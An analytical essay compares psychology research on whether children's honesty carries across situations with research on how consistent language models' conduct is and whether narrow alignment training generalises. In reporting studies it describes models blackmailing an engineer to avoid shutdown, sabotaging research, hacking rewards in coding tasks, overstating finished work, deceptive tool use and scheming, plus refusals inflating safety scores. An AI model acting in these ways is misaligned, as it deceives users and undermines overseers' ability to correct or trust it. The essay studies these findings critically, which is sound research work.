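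Of the 268 children, 198 peeked, including 88% of the three-year-olds and 68% of the seven-year-olds. The experimenter came back, covered the toy and read one of four stories. In *Pinocchio*, a puppet's nose grows when he lies. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, a shepherd boy lies so often that nobody believes him when a real wolf comes, and it eats him. In *George Washington and the Cherry Tree*, George admits to his father that he cut down the tree, and his father praises his honesty. The control group heard *The Tortoise and the Hare*, which has nothing to do with lying. The experimenter then asked each child to tell the truth and say whether they had peeked.

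The researchers had expected all three moral stories to work, but only the one about Washington significantly increased confessions. Among children who heard it, the odds of lying were about a third of those in the control group. Lee and colleagues describe these children as "more than three times less likely to lie", which is misleading because odds are not probabilities. They estimate that lying fell by only about 18%. For example, if 90% of peekers lied after the control story and 74% after the one about Washington, lying would fall by about 18%, while the odds of lying would fall from 9 to 1 to a little under 3 to 1.

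Lee and colleagues suspected that this story worked because it rewards honesty, whereas the stories that failed punish lying. To test this, they read another 60 children a version in which George lies, his father finds out, takes away his axe and tells him how disappointed he is. These children did not differ significantly from the control group. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chopping the Cherry Tree* concludes that emphasising the value of honesty works better than dwelling on the harm of dishonesty.

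That explanation is plausible, but the second experiment supports it only weakly. Lee and colleagues compared each version of the story with the control story but did not report comparing the two versions with each other. They also reused the first experiment's results for the original story, so the second experiment did not replicate the main finding. All the evidence for the benefit comes from one group of 60 children, some of whom never peeked and so had nothing to confess.

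The instructions also differed. Before the crucial question, the experimenter told children who had heard the original Washington story to be like George, but told the others *not* to be like Pinocchio or the shepherd boy. A four-year-old may find it easier to copy someone than to avoid copying him. Lee and colleagues changed only the story's ending in the second experiment, so the children who heard the new version were apparently asked to be like George just after hearing that he had lied. A better replication would give every group the same neutral request for the truth.

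Even if the effect is real, it looks more like the result of a prompt than of a new disposition. The children heard the story after they had peeked, so it could not have made them less likely to cheat. It described a child in almost exactly their position, who had done something forbidden and faced an adult's question about it. The experimenter then mentioned George again seconds before asking whether they had peeked. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only an immediate effect and do not know whether the story would work without the instruction to copy its hero.

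An instruction earlier in the conversation can likewise make a language model behave better without changing its parameters. Researchers could look for a disposition in children by reading them the story and testing them the following week. A different adult, without mentioning George Washington, would give them a chance to lie about their score at cards.

### Practice, reasons and surroundings

One explanation of how honesty could spread from lessons to the rest of life comes from Aristotle, who thought that we become just by doing just acts, much as people become builders by building. The philosopher Julia Annas develops this idea in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) by comparing a virtue to a practical skill. A beginner at the piano copies her teacher. To become good, she has to understand why the teacher plays as she does and want to improve for herself. Then she can play pieces that nobody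 has taught her. On this view, practice in honesty will spread only as the child comes to understand what she is practising.

Annas's account gives a reason to doubt programmes that reward good behaviour without explaining it. Kohn, a critic of character education, describes a Californian elementary school that gave "Bonus Bucks" to classes the principal judged well behaved. The children practised behaving well, but they may have learned only to do so when the principal might be looking. Annas would not expect that to carry over to other situations, such as a card game.

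Kohlberg relied on argument about dilemmas. A second theory, from the psychologist Martin Hoffman, emphasises *induction*, in which a parent explains to a child how her behaviour has affected someone else. A parent might say, "He's crying because he spent all morning on that tower and you knocked it down." This is meant to make the child feel sorry for the boy, connect the feeling with what she did, and remember it when she is tempted to hurt someone in a different way. Induction resembles Burton's second route, in which words connect situations that have little else in common.

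Lee and colleagues note that children whose parents reason with them in this way tend to be more helpful and to break fewer rules. But parents may also find it easier to reason with a child who already behaves well. The version of the Washington story in which George lies includes some of the same elements, such as the father's disappointment and an explanation of the punishment, and it did not reduce lying. This is only weak evidence against Hoffman, because one picture book is much less exposure than years of conversation with a parent.

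Lessons may also fail to carry over because children use different words in different situations. Hartshorne and May wrote that many a boy has separate vocabularies for Sunday school, the dinner table and the alley, and "never mixes them". If Mara uses the word "cheating" only at school, discussing it there will not help her play honestly at cards.

The third theory is that children behave well when the people and rules around them make good behaviour normal. Education Next argues that every school creates a moral climate, intentionally or not, which has a lasting effect on its students. Kohlberg himself moved towards this view. In the 1970s he helped set up a small school in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where students and teachers voted on the rules and shared responsibility for keeping them.

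The Inquiry's best evidence for this theory is that classes with better moral knowledge cheated much less, though knowledge barely predicted cheating in individual pupils. Hartshorne and May found the same pattern for helpfulness. Among 387 pupils in 13 classes, scores on a test about the causes of people's successes and misfortunes correlated at only 0.24 with how helpful each pupil was. For class averages the correlation was 0.71, or 0.65 with intelligence held constant. However, teachers provided the helpfulness scores, and a teacher who is fond of her class may rate all her pupils generously. Thirteen classes is also a very small sample.

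These results suggest that children's behaviour *in class* depends more on their surroundings than on their moral knowledge. They do not show transfer, which would require a child from an honest class to stay honest at home. The federal trial doesn't settle the question either, because it mostly tested adding lessons to schools rather than changing the schools themselves. According to Education Week, the programmes increased the number of classroom activities but did not improve schoolwide strategies or teachers' own habits, such as modelling politeness and involving students in decisions.

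Evidence against Annas's theory is even harder to find. When a programme fails, her supporters can say that the children practised too briefly or never understood the point of it. This may well be true, but no failure can count against the theory unless they say in advance how much practice is enough and how to recognise understanding.

The three theories lead to different predictions about a child, Mara, who spends two years in a class where hardly anyone cheats and then moves to a class at another school where nearly everyone does. If her old surroundings kept her honest, she should soon cheat about as much as her new classmates. If she learned reasons for honesty that she cares about, she should resist cheating, and should also be more honest at home if she sees that the same reasons apply there. If she practised honesty with growing understanding, she should most easily resist the temptations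 she practised on, and should handle unfamiliar ones better the more she understood.

Researchers could test these predictions by randomly assigning some classes to practise honest behaviour, some to practise it and discuss the reasons for it, and some to have new rules and ways of marking but no lessons on honesty. They would then have to test the children at their next schools, using examiners who did not know which kind of class each child had been in.

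## Are language models consistent from one situation to another?

In the studies of schoolchildren, it was obvious who the person was. If Mara is honest on Monday and dishonest on Friday, she is inconsistent, because she is the same girl on both days. With a language model, we first have to decide what counts as the same individual.

### What counts as the person?

One candidate for the "person" in a language model is its parameters (its *weights*), which stay the same in every conversation until the developer trains the model again. If the weights are the person, a model is inconsistent when it tells one user the truth and deceives another, but also when it tells the truth in one conversation and plays a convincing liar in the next to help a user rehearse a play.

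Another candidate is the persona, such as the Assistant. The liar in the play is then a different character, and his lies don't count against the Assistant's honesty. We judge actors in the same way. But a developer could then excuse any bad behaviour by saying that some other persona took over. Doris's complaint about traits that no behaviour could disprove applies here too, unless researchers can identify the persona by something other than its good conduct.

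We could also treat each conversation as a separate person. Earlier messages affect the model's later replies in the same conversation, but they don't carry over to the next one unless the developer adds memory. Two conversations are then like identical twins with the same upbringing. If one twin lies and the other doesn't, neither is inconsistent. On this view, a model is inconsistent only if its behavior changes within a conversation, for example if it starts out truthful and ends up deceptive.

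*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward et al., 2024), an early proposal, defines a trait such as truthfulness as a consistent pattern in a model's behaviour, regardless of what goes on inside the model. The pattern may hold throughout a conversation whatever came before, or it may mirror the model's earlier replies, so that one falsehood makes another more likely. A model that mirrors its earlier replies could look consistent within each conversation and still behave very differently from one conversation to another.

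Companies also build models into larger systems. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes a bare model from an *agent*, which is a model inside a *scaffold*. The scaffold is software that gives the model information, memory and instructions, and turns its output into actions such as sending an email. The same model may behave as differently in two scaffolds as two different people would.

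For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the weights seem the best thing to assess for consistency, because the developer is responsible for every conversation they produce, under any persona or scaffold. Users of a single product may care only about the agent in that product.

A language model's replies are partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers can ask the question a thousand times from exactly the same starting point, which they can't do with a child, and count how often each answer comes up. This lets them separate a reliable effect of the situation from chance. Nelsen, Grinder and Mutterer could not do this because they observed each child only once in each task.

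### Do models that behave well on one test behave well on others?

The broadest evidence on rank-order consistency comes from OpenAI's June 2026 paper, in which Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 of the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations of conduct. The evaluations covered, among other things, deception, harmful requests, *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and *reward hacking* (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

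The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. To test whether this was due to chance, the researchers shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles, the average fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the observed average is unlikely to be due to chance.

The first principal component accounted for 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3–20.8% in the shuffled data. The shuffled figures are high because chance alone produces a large first component when there are only 13 models. But if every pair of evaluations had correlated at 0.107, the first component would have accounted for about 13%. The 28.2% figure suggests that some evaluations correlate strongly while others are hardly related.

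The individual correlations fit this. Two tests of sycophancy correlated strongly, as did two tests of whether a model admits that it lacks the information to answer. Hartshorne and May likewise found that children behaved fairly consistently on tests of the same kind. But two tests of reward hacking did not correlate strongly, so sharing a label does not guarantee that tests will give consistent results.

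Some of this may reflect capability rather than character. A test of factual accuracy, for example, favours a model that knows more. When Jagadeesh and colleagues removed the part of each score that they could predict from tests of science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation fell to 0.063. The share of variance explained by the first component hardly changed, at 28.8%.

What remains may not be a general good disposition. If OpenAI improved its safety training between o3 and GPT-5.5, the newer models would do better on many evaluations at once, whether the training gave them a general trait or addressed each problem separately. Similarly, if a school drilled its pupils on each of the Inquiry's tests, comparing them with pupils from another school would show correlated scores across the tests.

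Comparing 0.107 with the children's 0.23 does not show that models are half as consistent. With only thirteen related models from one company, two unrelated evaluations will often correlate at 0.3 or −0.3 by chance. The models may also behave so similarly that their order depends on trivial differences, as with the honest children of the invented Group B.

The scoring also differs, because a model's score averages its responses to many prompts, which removes much of the chance error that lowers correlations between single acts. This should have made the models look more consistent than the children. But the 33 evaluations range from moral reasoning to medical advice, and we wouldn't expect scores on them to correlate as closely as different forms of cheating do. We also have no common scale for judging whether a model behaved equally well on two evaluations. The comparison does support the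 modest conclusion that, for these models as for the children, doing well on one test is a poor guide to doing well on a different one.

The aggregation formula that supported Epstein's reply to Mischel also applies here. If 33 evaluations correlate at 0.107, their average has a reliability of about 0.80. With 50 evaluations, the reliability would be about 0.86. So a developer who averages dozens of weakly correlated evaluations can get a ranking of models that another set of similar evaluations would largely reproduce.

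The same formula implies that the average of 32 evaluations should correlate at only about 0.29 with the one left out. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the first component of the other evaluations to predict each one in turn, and the average correlation was 0.288. The close match is partly luck, since a first component is not a simple average. At that correlation, the model with the better overall record of two would also do better on a new evaluation a little under 60% of the time. This is useful for choosing between models, but it gives a developer little reason to be confident about how a model will behave in a kind of situation that nobody has tested.

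### Can an irrelevant story change a model's choices?

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a single model changes when its situation does, which correlations across models can't show. They borrowed the idea from the situationist experiments on people. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but had no bearing on the moral choice that followed. In one unpleasant story, a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve outside a railway station. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party.

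The model read a story, then the word "Later", then a dilemma with two possible actions. In 687 of the dilemmas the right action was clear, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring him. The researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose the action that followed the relevant moral rule. These are the averages for the clear-cut dilemmas:

| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
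|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama's figure fell the most, by almost 30 points, but a neutral story produced about two-thirds of that fall, so any long passage seems to disrupt this small model. Qwen provides better evidence that the unpleasantness matters, because a neutral story did not lower its figure, while an unpleasant one lowered it by 12 points. GPT-4.1's figure fell by only about one point, but its chance of choosing the wrong action rose from roughly 2 in 1,000 to 12 in 1,000, which could matter in a system that millions of people use.

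These changes are all much smaller than the 84-point gap between callers who found a dime and callers who didn't. The models also chose the right action most of the time in every condition. But they were only answering questions about what they would do, and people who hear Milgram's experiment described also predict that people will behave far better than he observed.

The effects were less consistent when Shaw and colleagues asked the models to judge other people. The researchers expected unpleasant stories to make the models harsher. After those stories, Qwen's probability of answering "wrong" on 500 short questions about whether something is wrong rose from 12% to 33%. But on 250 long posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, its probability of blaming the writer alone fell from 49% to 12%. Neutral and pleasant stories also cut that probability by more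 than half. Irrelevant text clearly affected Qwen's judgements, but a bad mood doesn't explain the overall pattern.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and it increased the effect for Gemma and Llama. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect in clear-cut dilemmas but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen reasoned that an earlier experience with a messy roommate "might influence their decision" and put the user in a bad mood. Qwen seems to have been predicting what someone in the story would do next.

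Whether this is inconsistency depends on whether we count the weights or the persona as the person. If we count the weights, the model made a worse moral choice for no good reason. If we count the persona, the story may have led the model to portray a different, more irritable character, whose choices make sense for him. In either case, a user who wanted good advice would not get it.

Three of the four models are small enough to run on the researchers' gaming graphics cards, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, is no longer among the strongest, so we can't infer how large the effect would be in the best models of late 2026. Greater size alone may not remove the effect, since in some model families the larger model was more sensitive. Pictures generally had weaker effects than stories, and never moved the average by more than about 2.2 points in the two models tested with them.

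### Does a model's personality depend on where it is?

In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard human personality questionnaire in 12 imagined circumstances. Six were places, such as a bar, a campus or a workplace, and six were life events, such as marriage, divorce or losing a job. The questionnaire measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and other negative feelings). They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, along with two agents that used GPT-4o-mini.

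Without any special circumstances, the models gave very similar answers each time, which is good evidence that their answers to this questionnaire are stable over time. Adding circumstances changed the answers. After an imagined divorce, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 higher on neuroticism, on scales with a maximum of 60. AutoGen, one of the agents, lost nearly 20 points of conscientiousness in several of the places, whereas GPT-4o-mini on its own typically lost about 2. This difference suggests that the answers depend on more than the model's weights.

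The exact sizes may be unreliable, because the changes Yu and colleagues describe in words don't fit well with the coefficients in their tables. For example, they say divorce changed Claude Sonnet 4's scores by more than 12 points on several traits, but the average coefficient they report for divorce is 0.071, the lowest of the six life events for Claude. They also describe Gemini as comparatively stable, although its coefficients for life events are by far the largest.

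A change in these answers is also hard to interpret. The researchers instructed each model to take the circumstances into account, so a model told it had just lost its job may have answered as an unemployed person would. In another part of the study, GPT-4o-mini scored 52.5 on extraversion when told to be highly extraverted and 20.9 when told not to be. Because the model will answer as whichever character we request, the questionnaire mainly measures how well it can portray characters. Honesty is also not one of the five traits it covers.

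Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for the same five traits in the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate patterns called features. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions. Both reactions in a pair were to the same situation, but one was high in the trait and the other low. They looked for features that were more active for one than the other, then strengthened or weakened a chosen feature while the model gave advice about a wide range of new situations.

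Strengthening the extraversion feature raised the share of extraverted choices from 45% to 66%, and reversing it lowered the share to 40%. Strengthening the neuroticism feature raised the share of neurotic choices from 21% to 44%, and reversing it lowered the share to 10%. The openness feature moved its share by only about two points upward and less than one downward. Changing trait features also affected other social tasks. For example, increasing agreeableness improved anger management but worsened performance on some tasks that required the model to act on its own behalf.

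These results suggest that a single internal feature can influence a model's choices in many situations, which is evidence against the idea that the choices in each situation have their own unconnected cause. But they don't measure how consistent the model normally is. Similarly, a drug that made everyone more talkative would not show that people who are talkative in one situation are normally talkative in others. To measure normal consistency, Zhang and colleagues would have to leave the feature alone and record how much its activity varied between situations. The shares are also averages, so they could combine large changes in some situations with no change in others.

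### Do models do what they say they would do?

The studies of distractors and personality both rely on what models write about imagined situations. The children who condemned Helen's cheating and cheated anyway give us a reason to distrust such evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that many current safety assessments of models lack *construct validity*, meaning that they don't measure what they claim to measure. They criticize any assessment in which researchers give a model a short description, ask it for a judgement or a choice, and then draw conclusions about how safely it will behave in use. Their criticism covers the collection of dilemmas that Shaw and colleagues used.

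Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that an assessment of this kind assumes that a bare model's answers predict what an agent built on it will do, and that behaviour in some real situations predicts behaviour in others. They concentrate on the first assumption and doubt it because an agent receives far more information than a bare model, can take many more actions, keeps responding to the results of what it has done, and often has a memory and a procedure for planning.

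They illustrate the difference with a model that is about to be replaced. A questionnaire would state this, add that the model could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. An agent working in a company would instead see messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email announcing tomorrow's update, and a folder of files on how to install it. Nobody would point out that there was a moral decision to make. To predict its own conduct, the model would have to know what it would notice in these materials and what it would do next. Similarly, some of the hurried seminary students did not notice that they had a decision to make.

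Some of the evidence for this argument is strong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried out the same requests as agents, even though no one had used a trick to defeat their training. Another study found that standard training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not when it acted as an agent. Other evidence seems less relevant. One scaffold raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, but this shows that scaffolds make models more capable, which can happen without any change in character.

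Even if the argument is right, questionnaires could still be useful for ranking models. Agents might behave worse than their models' answers suggest, but the models with the best answers might still make the best-behaved agents. Researchers could check this by giving many models both questionnaires and tests of their behavior as agents, then correlating the results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe the evidence as preliminary and the main assumption as an open empirical question.

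In OpenAI's paper, a comparison model that received only ordinary training scored 0.94 out of 1 on an evaluation that Jagadeesh and colleagues label "alignment questions", but misbehaved in 91.3% of cases on a test of deceptive tool use. Researchers design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so 91.3% is not an estimate of how often the model would deceive ordinary users. Still, someone who had seen only the 0.94 score would probably not have expected the model to misbehave so often on the second test.

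Zhang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Han and others in which instructions to adopt a personality changed how models described themselves but had only a weak effect on their behaviour in particular situations. Similarly, adults' scores on the truthfulness questionnaire hardly predicted whether they would tell a kind lie about an essay.

### Dishonest about the work, candid about the dishonesty

People who work with current models have noticed a more specific inconsistency. A model reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't, or exploits a loophole to pass a test, which we would call dishonest in a colleague. When the user points this out, the model often admits it and seems embarrassed, then does it again later. A person who had deceived us this way would be more likely to get defensive or tell a second lie to cover up the first.

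If this is right, the dishonesty is close to one of Doris's local traits, because it affects the model's reports on its own work but not its answers to questions about those reports. A comparable child in the Inquiry would change her answers with the key in front of her but tell the truth when the examiner asked whether she had cheated.

This evidence is informal, though, and biased, because users can't report overstatements that a model successfully concealed. It is also hard to interpret cases where a model apologises and then overstates again. If the second overstatement happens in a new conversation, the model usually has no record of the apology, so it has not gone back on it as a person would.

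The admission may not be honest either. Developers train models to be agreeable, and a model that agrees with whatever the user says will confess when accused. Researchers could test this by giving models some tasks they can complete and some they can't, then accusing them of overstating their work in both cases. A candid model would admit only to the false reports. A sycophantic one would apologise for the true ones too, so we couldn't use its confessions to judge whether its dishonesty is limited to the work itself.

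## Does training a model on narrow good behaviour improve it elsewhere?

Several groups have directly tested whether training a model on one kind of good conduct improves other kinds, using training as narrow as medical conversations or refusing to help harass people. Developers can't infer the answer from the weak correlations between tests of a model's conduct.

### Medical conversations and cheating at code

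In their health experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes responses, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Health conversations in which the grader rewarded beneficial behaviour made up 5% of one model's training. The other model got more of the company's standard material instead, so both had the same amount of training.

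The researchers had a language model write these conversations. They gave it descriptions of a trait and a domain, and asked for realistic situations where good conduct requires more than ordinary helpfulness or a flat refusal. For example, a user might make an unsupported medical claim that the responding model should correct, or need to come off a medication safely. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

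Of the health-trained model's gains on 17 of the 19 evaluations outside health, 14 were statistically significant, and it did significantly worse on one evaluation. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points. These are four of the results, on a scale where 1 is best:

| Evaluation | Standard model | Health-trained model | Significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking in impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | Yes |
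| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | Yes |
| "Alignment questions" | 0.940 | 0.983 | Yes |
| Avoiding general misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | No |

The coding result is the most surprising, because impossible coding tasks look nothing like questions about medication. A model that appears to complete an impossible task has exploited a flaw in the checks. The health-trained model's score of 0.400 is still too poor for it to be trusted with such tasks.

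The gain on general misalignment could easily be due to chance, because a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the health training had made no difference. The standard model also scored high to begin with, leaving less room for improvement than in the coding tasks. We have good evidence that several specific kinds of misconduct became rarer, but not that this broad measure improved.

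The significance tests are also limited because they account for chance in the test questions but not in the training, and Jagadeesh and colleagues describe only one model of each kind. If the health-trained model became more scrupulous by luck, many of its 19 scores would rise together. A study comparing one class that had honesty lessons with one that didn't would have the same problem, however many tests the pupils took.

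### Simpler explanations

The other models in the paper make luck a less likely explanation. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one on conversations from 12 domains, including law, education and creative writing. It beat the standard model on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, by an average of 9.1 points, though it did significantly worse on three. They trained another without the health and science conversations, and it still improved on health evaluations.

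The researchers checked several other explanations using the 12-domain model. These checks tell us only indirectly about the health-trained model.

To test whether the conversations alone could explain the improvement, the researchers trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being helpful and following instructions. It showed no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding beneficial behaviour significantly improved seven of them. The conversations alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

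A model could also score better just by refusing more requests. The 12-domain model refused in 23.9% of cases across the conduct evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only the cases in which neither model refused, the 12-domain model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110.

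That average makes the transfer look larger than it was, because seven of the 20 evaluations measured traits the training had directly rewarded. On the other 13, the average gain works out at about 0.06. The score for avoiding reward hacking in code still rose from 0.145 to 0.364. But the gain almost vanished on tests of deception in written reasoning and *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developers' wishes. More frequent refusals therefore can't explain the whole effect, but they may explain most of it on some tests.

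Even the coding result depends on how researchers measure it. In a separate check of whether a monitor could spot misbehaviour, the standard and 12-domain models each misbehaved on just under half of the impossible coding tasks.

The training may also have made the model better at recognising tests, much as a child might leave the dime in the puzzle box because she suspects a trap. Jagadeesh and colleagues say they haven't ruled this out. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used material from real use of the company's products, which should look less like a test. The 12-domain model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain across all 16 was only 3.6 points. The overall average was 9.1, so the average gain on the other 37 must have been about 11.5. Real use may offer fewer temptations, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the model recognised the artificial tests.

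The 12-domain model also became more capable, scoring 7.1 points higher than the standard model on a software engineering test and 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions. This should reassure developers who worry that good conduct will make a model less useful. But it also makes the experiment harder to interpret, because some of the improvement in conduct may have come from greater ability.

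### How narrow was the health training?

The health training was limited to one domain, but it probably covered many traits. The full dataset was built around 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious risks and willingness to accept correction. Another, "constraint-honest pragmatism", means pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate, which rules out exploiting a flaw in a coding task.

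If the health conversations rewarded that trait, the coding test measured trained behaviour in a new setting. In that case, the result is evidence that a trait can spread from one domain to another, as a global trait must, but much weaker evidence that training one good trait brings others with it. Suppose Mara's teacher covers honesty, fairness and patience, but only through stories set in a hospital. If Mara then plays more fairly at cards, she has applied a trait she was taught to a new setting, but she hasn't shown a trait that the lessons left out.

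Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their evaluations may share underlying features with the traits they trained. They consider this part of their hypothesis, because they suspect that good conduct depends on a fairly small number of general tendencies. To test this more strictly, they could reward only truthfulness in medical conversations, then check whether the model became fairer when answering legal questions.

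### From harassment to chemical weapons

Del Pinal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on a narrower kind of conduct, mostly refusing harmful requests. Before the safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 test requests.

They also tested whether the ethical theory behind the training matters. They wrote four *constitutions*, or lists of principles for a model to follow. The consequentialist constitution judges actions by their results, and the deontological one judges them by duties that hold regardless of results. The virtuous constitution draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The subordinate one adapts his account of the "natural slave", so that humans set all the model's goals.

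A much larger model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite the small model's harmful answers. One request was for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. All four rewritten answers were refusals, but they gave different reasons. The consequentialist answer cited the pain to the colleague and the loss of trust in the team, and the deontological one cited each person's "inviolable dignity".

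The researchers then removed one category of harm from each narrow set of examples, so that they could test the models on something the training had not covered. They took out anything about chemical or biological harms from the harassment examples, and checked that the examples of illegal acts contained no misinformation. This table shows the percentage of harmful answers, so lower is better:

| Constitution | Broad training, all requests | Harassment training, all requests | Harassment training, chemical and biological | Illegal-acts training, all requests | Illegal-acts training, misinformation |
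|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 44.3 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 31.9 | 13.3 | 24.4 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 19.4 | 28.9 |
| No safety training | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 90.7 |

Narrow training greatly reduced harmful answers in every case, including in the categories the researchers had removed, but the size of the reduction varied. Models trained on harassment still gave harmful answers to 32–44% of the chemical and biological requests, compared with 8–14% for the broadly trained models.

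After harassment training under the virtuous constitution, the model still gave harmful answers to 9% of misinformation requests, 17% of requests about illegal acts, 37% of cybercrime requests and 44% of chemical and biological requests. This seems to fit Burton's idea that honesty spreads most easily between similar situations, since spreading lies about a colleague is more like misinformation than like making a poison. But under the subordinate constitution, harassment training worked worst on misinformation.

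The effects of training on illegal acts spread further, but "illegal" is a broad category that includes making chemical weapons and most hacking. The misinformation column is therefore the fairest test of these models, and their results there are impressive.

We still can't tell whether the models gained a good disposition or only a habit of refusing, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Half the training examples were ordinary helpful answers, which should discourage indiscriminate refusal. But Del Pinal and colleagues report no test with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to poison rats in a barn. A rule such as "refuse anything that sounds nasty" could explain most of the results in the table.

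The subordinate constitution produced the most harmful answers overall in all three kinds of training. One likely reason is that it tells the model to accept the user's guidance, which is a poor basis for refusing requests. The ranking of the other three depended on the training. The virtuous models did best after broad training, but the consequentialist model did best after training on harassment.

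Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a set of principles partly by how well it works beyond the training examples. The advice is sensible, but their evidence for ranking these three constitutions is thin. After harassment training, the consequentialist model gave harmful answers 18.5% of the time and the virtuous one 22.0%. The researchers tested this difference for significance by treating five answers to each of the 240 requests as 1,200 independent observations. If a model tends to answer the same request in the same way, the gap could easily be due to chance.

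The constitutions also affected what the models said about ethics in general. The researchers asked whether the models endorsed statements such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". After harassment training, the consequentialist model gave the utilitarian answer to 84% of the relevant statements and the deontological answer to 32%. For the deontological model, the figures were 35% and 96%. So the models generalized a style of moral reasoning as well as a habit of refusing. But the training answers were full of phrases like "inviolable dignity", so the models may have learned to use philosophical language without acting on it.

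### A small test with bioethics

Students on a Harvard course in AI safety fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters on about 6,000 bioethics questions, with answers based on four standard principles of medical ethics. The model's average score for good conduct on 50 questions about environmental policy rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100.

This result is very preliminary. The students used one larger model to write the training answers and test questions and to grade the results, so the small model may have learned mainly to write in a style that the larger model scores highly. In one example, the original model answered a question about fishing quotas with a list of pros and cons, while the fine-tuned model gave a shorter answer that took a position. The second answer may be better, but it isn't clearly more ethical.

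An earlier attempt with about 600 training questions failed. The students also found that training the small model on its own answers to everyday requests improved its conduct scores on a different set of questions. The improvement on environmental policy may therefore have had little to do with ethics.

### Do reasons spread further than examples?

Some of Anthropic's Claude models did not reliably carry good conduct over from conversation to work as agents. In fictional tests that gave them access to a company's email, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a short summary of the research that followed, reports that a scaled-down version of this training only slightly reduced such behaviour in a smaller model.

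*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to fix the problem. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in situations that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained copies of it on different sets of examples. The table gives the size of each set in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

| Additional training | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
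|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar temptations, resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, resisted with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The model always resisted in the sets of similar temptations. To get examples with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added an instruction when the model wrote its responses, then deleted it before training. With the instruction, the model was more likely to discuss why the tempting act was wrong instead of simply ignoring the temptation.

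The advice set is better evidence of transfer because it differs so much from the tests. It contains only conversations in which the user faces a dilemma. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The model discusses the risks and suggests ways to respond faster while keeping people in control. Training on these conversations made the model behave better when it acted alone and faced a temptation itself. It also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on temptations.

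Training a model on situations like those in a test worked much less well outside such situations. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on temptations similar to those in the tests, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained in this way. Sonnet 4.5's good conduct in the blackmail test was therefore partly specific to situations like those in its training.

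Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best. Their results clearly show that the content of the examples matters, but it is less clear whether the reasons made the difference, because the most successful added instruction also told the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The responses may therefore have differed in attitude as well as explanation.

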